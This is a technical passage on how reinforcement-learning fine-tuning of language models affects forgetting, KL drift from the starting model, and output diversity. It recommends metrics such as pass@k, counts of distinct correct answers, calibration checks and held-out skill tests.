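Fine-tuning on one task can also damage unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO's reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and code. GRPO barely lowered these scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them much more when it reached similar accuracy on the new task.

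The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0‖π), the forward KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment with images, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model's own predictions. A model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning seems to protect old abilities by keeping the model close to where it started. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, which is evidence against the explanation from Lai and colleagues (2025)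 that reinforcement learning forgets less because it uses wrong answers as negative examples.

According to a theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, policy gradients with correct-or-wrong rewards converge to the fully correct model closest to the starting one. In the example, that model keeps the 9:1 ratio. The theorem describes exact reweighting better than ordinary gradient steps, which took the ratio to 80:1. The experiments are more convincing, but they cover models of moderate size. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why a larger KL on one task disrupts others.

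The reward also has to be sound. In the over-optimisation tests by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, language models trained with flawed reward models stopped stating simple facts, even with a KL penalty.

### What this means for a moving reference

If forgetting depends on the distance from the starting model, small steps don't prevent it by themselves, because the drift adds up over many rounds. But GRPO caused little forgetting even without any penalty, so moving the reference isn't necessarily harmful. The danger is that it allows very long runs, which may take the model well beyond the distances that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

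For correct-or-wrong rewards, exact tilting never takes the reverse KL above log(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting model solves the prompt. This holds however often the reference is updated. At a pass rate of 25%, the limit is 1.4, so a measured value of 20 would mean that the model has changed far more than the reward required.

The forward KL is also worth recording because it is more sensitive to lost answers. Tracking it takes little compute, because the developer samples answers from the starting model only once, then recalculates their probabilities after every round. The forward KL keeps rising as wrong answers disappear, so it is best to compare runs at equal accuracy.

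### What to measure

Pass@k shows whether a model has stopped solving some problems. If a starting model solves every problem 20% of the time, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. A trained model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. With n samples of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Comparing the two models at several values of k shows whether training improved reliability at the cost of range.

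Pass@k can't detect the loss of an alternative correct answer. In the 9:1 example, it is 100% before and after a collapse. To detect the loss, the developer has to count distinct correct answers. Sixteen samples contain an average of 1.8 distinct correct answers when the ratio is 9:1, but only 1.02 when it is 999:1.

Measured diversity depends on what counts as distinct. In the MARA test, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning. It makes sense to group mathematical solutions by method and code by algorithm, and to have people check a sample of the groups.

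Sampling settings can hide variety too. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If the choice between the two answers depended on one token, that temperature would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 39 to 1, and the cut-off would then remove the rare answer. Diversity tests should therefore use a temperature of 1 and no cut-off, even if the model will run with different settings for users.

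Calibration tests show whether the model's probabilities are still realistic. One test measures cross-entropy on held-out solutions, which rises when the model assigns them lower probability. With a correct-or-wrong reward, exact tilting makes every correct solution more likely, so cross-entropy should fall. In the coding experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised it well above the starting model's level. If most of the held-out solutions were correct, the rise came from the training rather than the target.

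Another test compares how often a model repeats an answer with how often that answer is right. Answers that appear in 80% of a model's samples should be right about 80% of the time. A collapsed model may give the same answer in almost every sample, even on questions it still gets wrong.

Before each reference update, the developer should test the model on skills that the reward does not measure. Using the same questions every time makes the comparison more precise. If training changes whether the model is right on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 70%, it would be about two percentage points.
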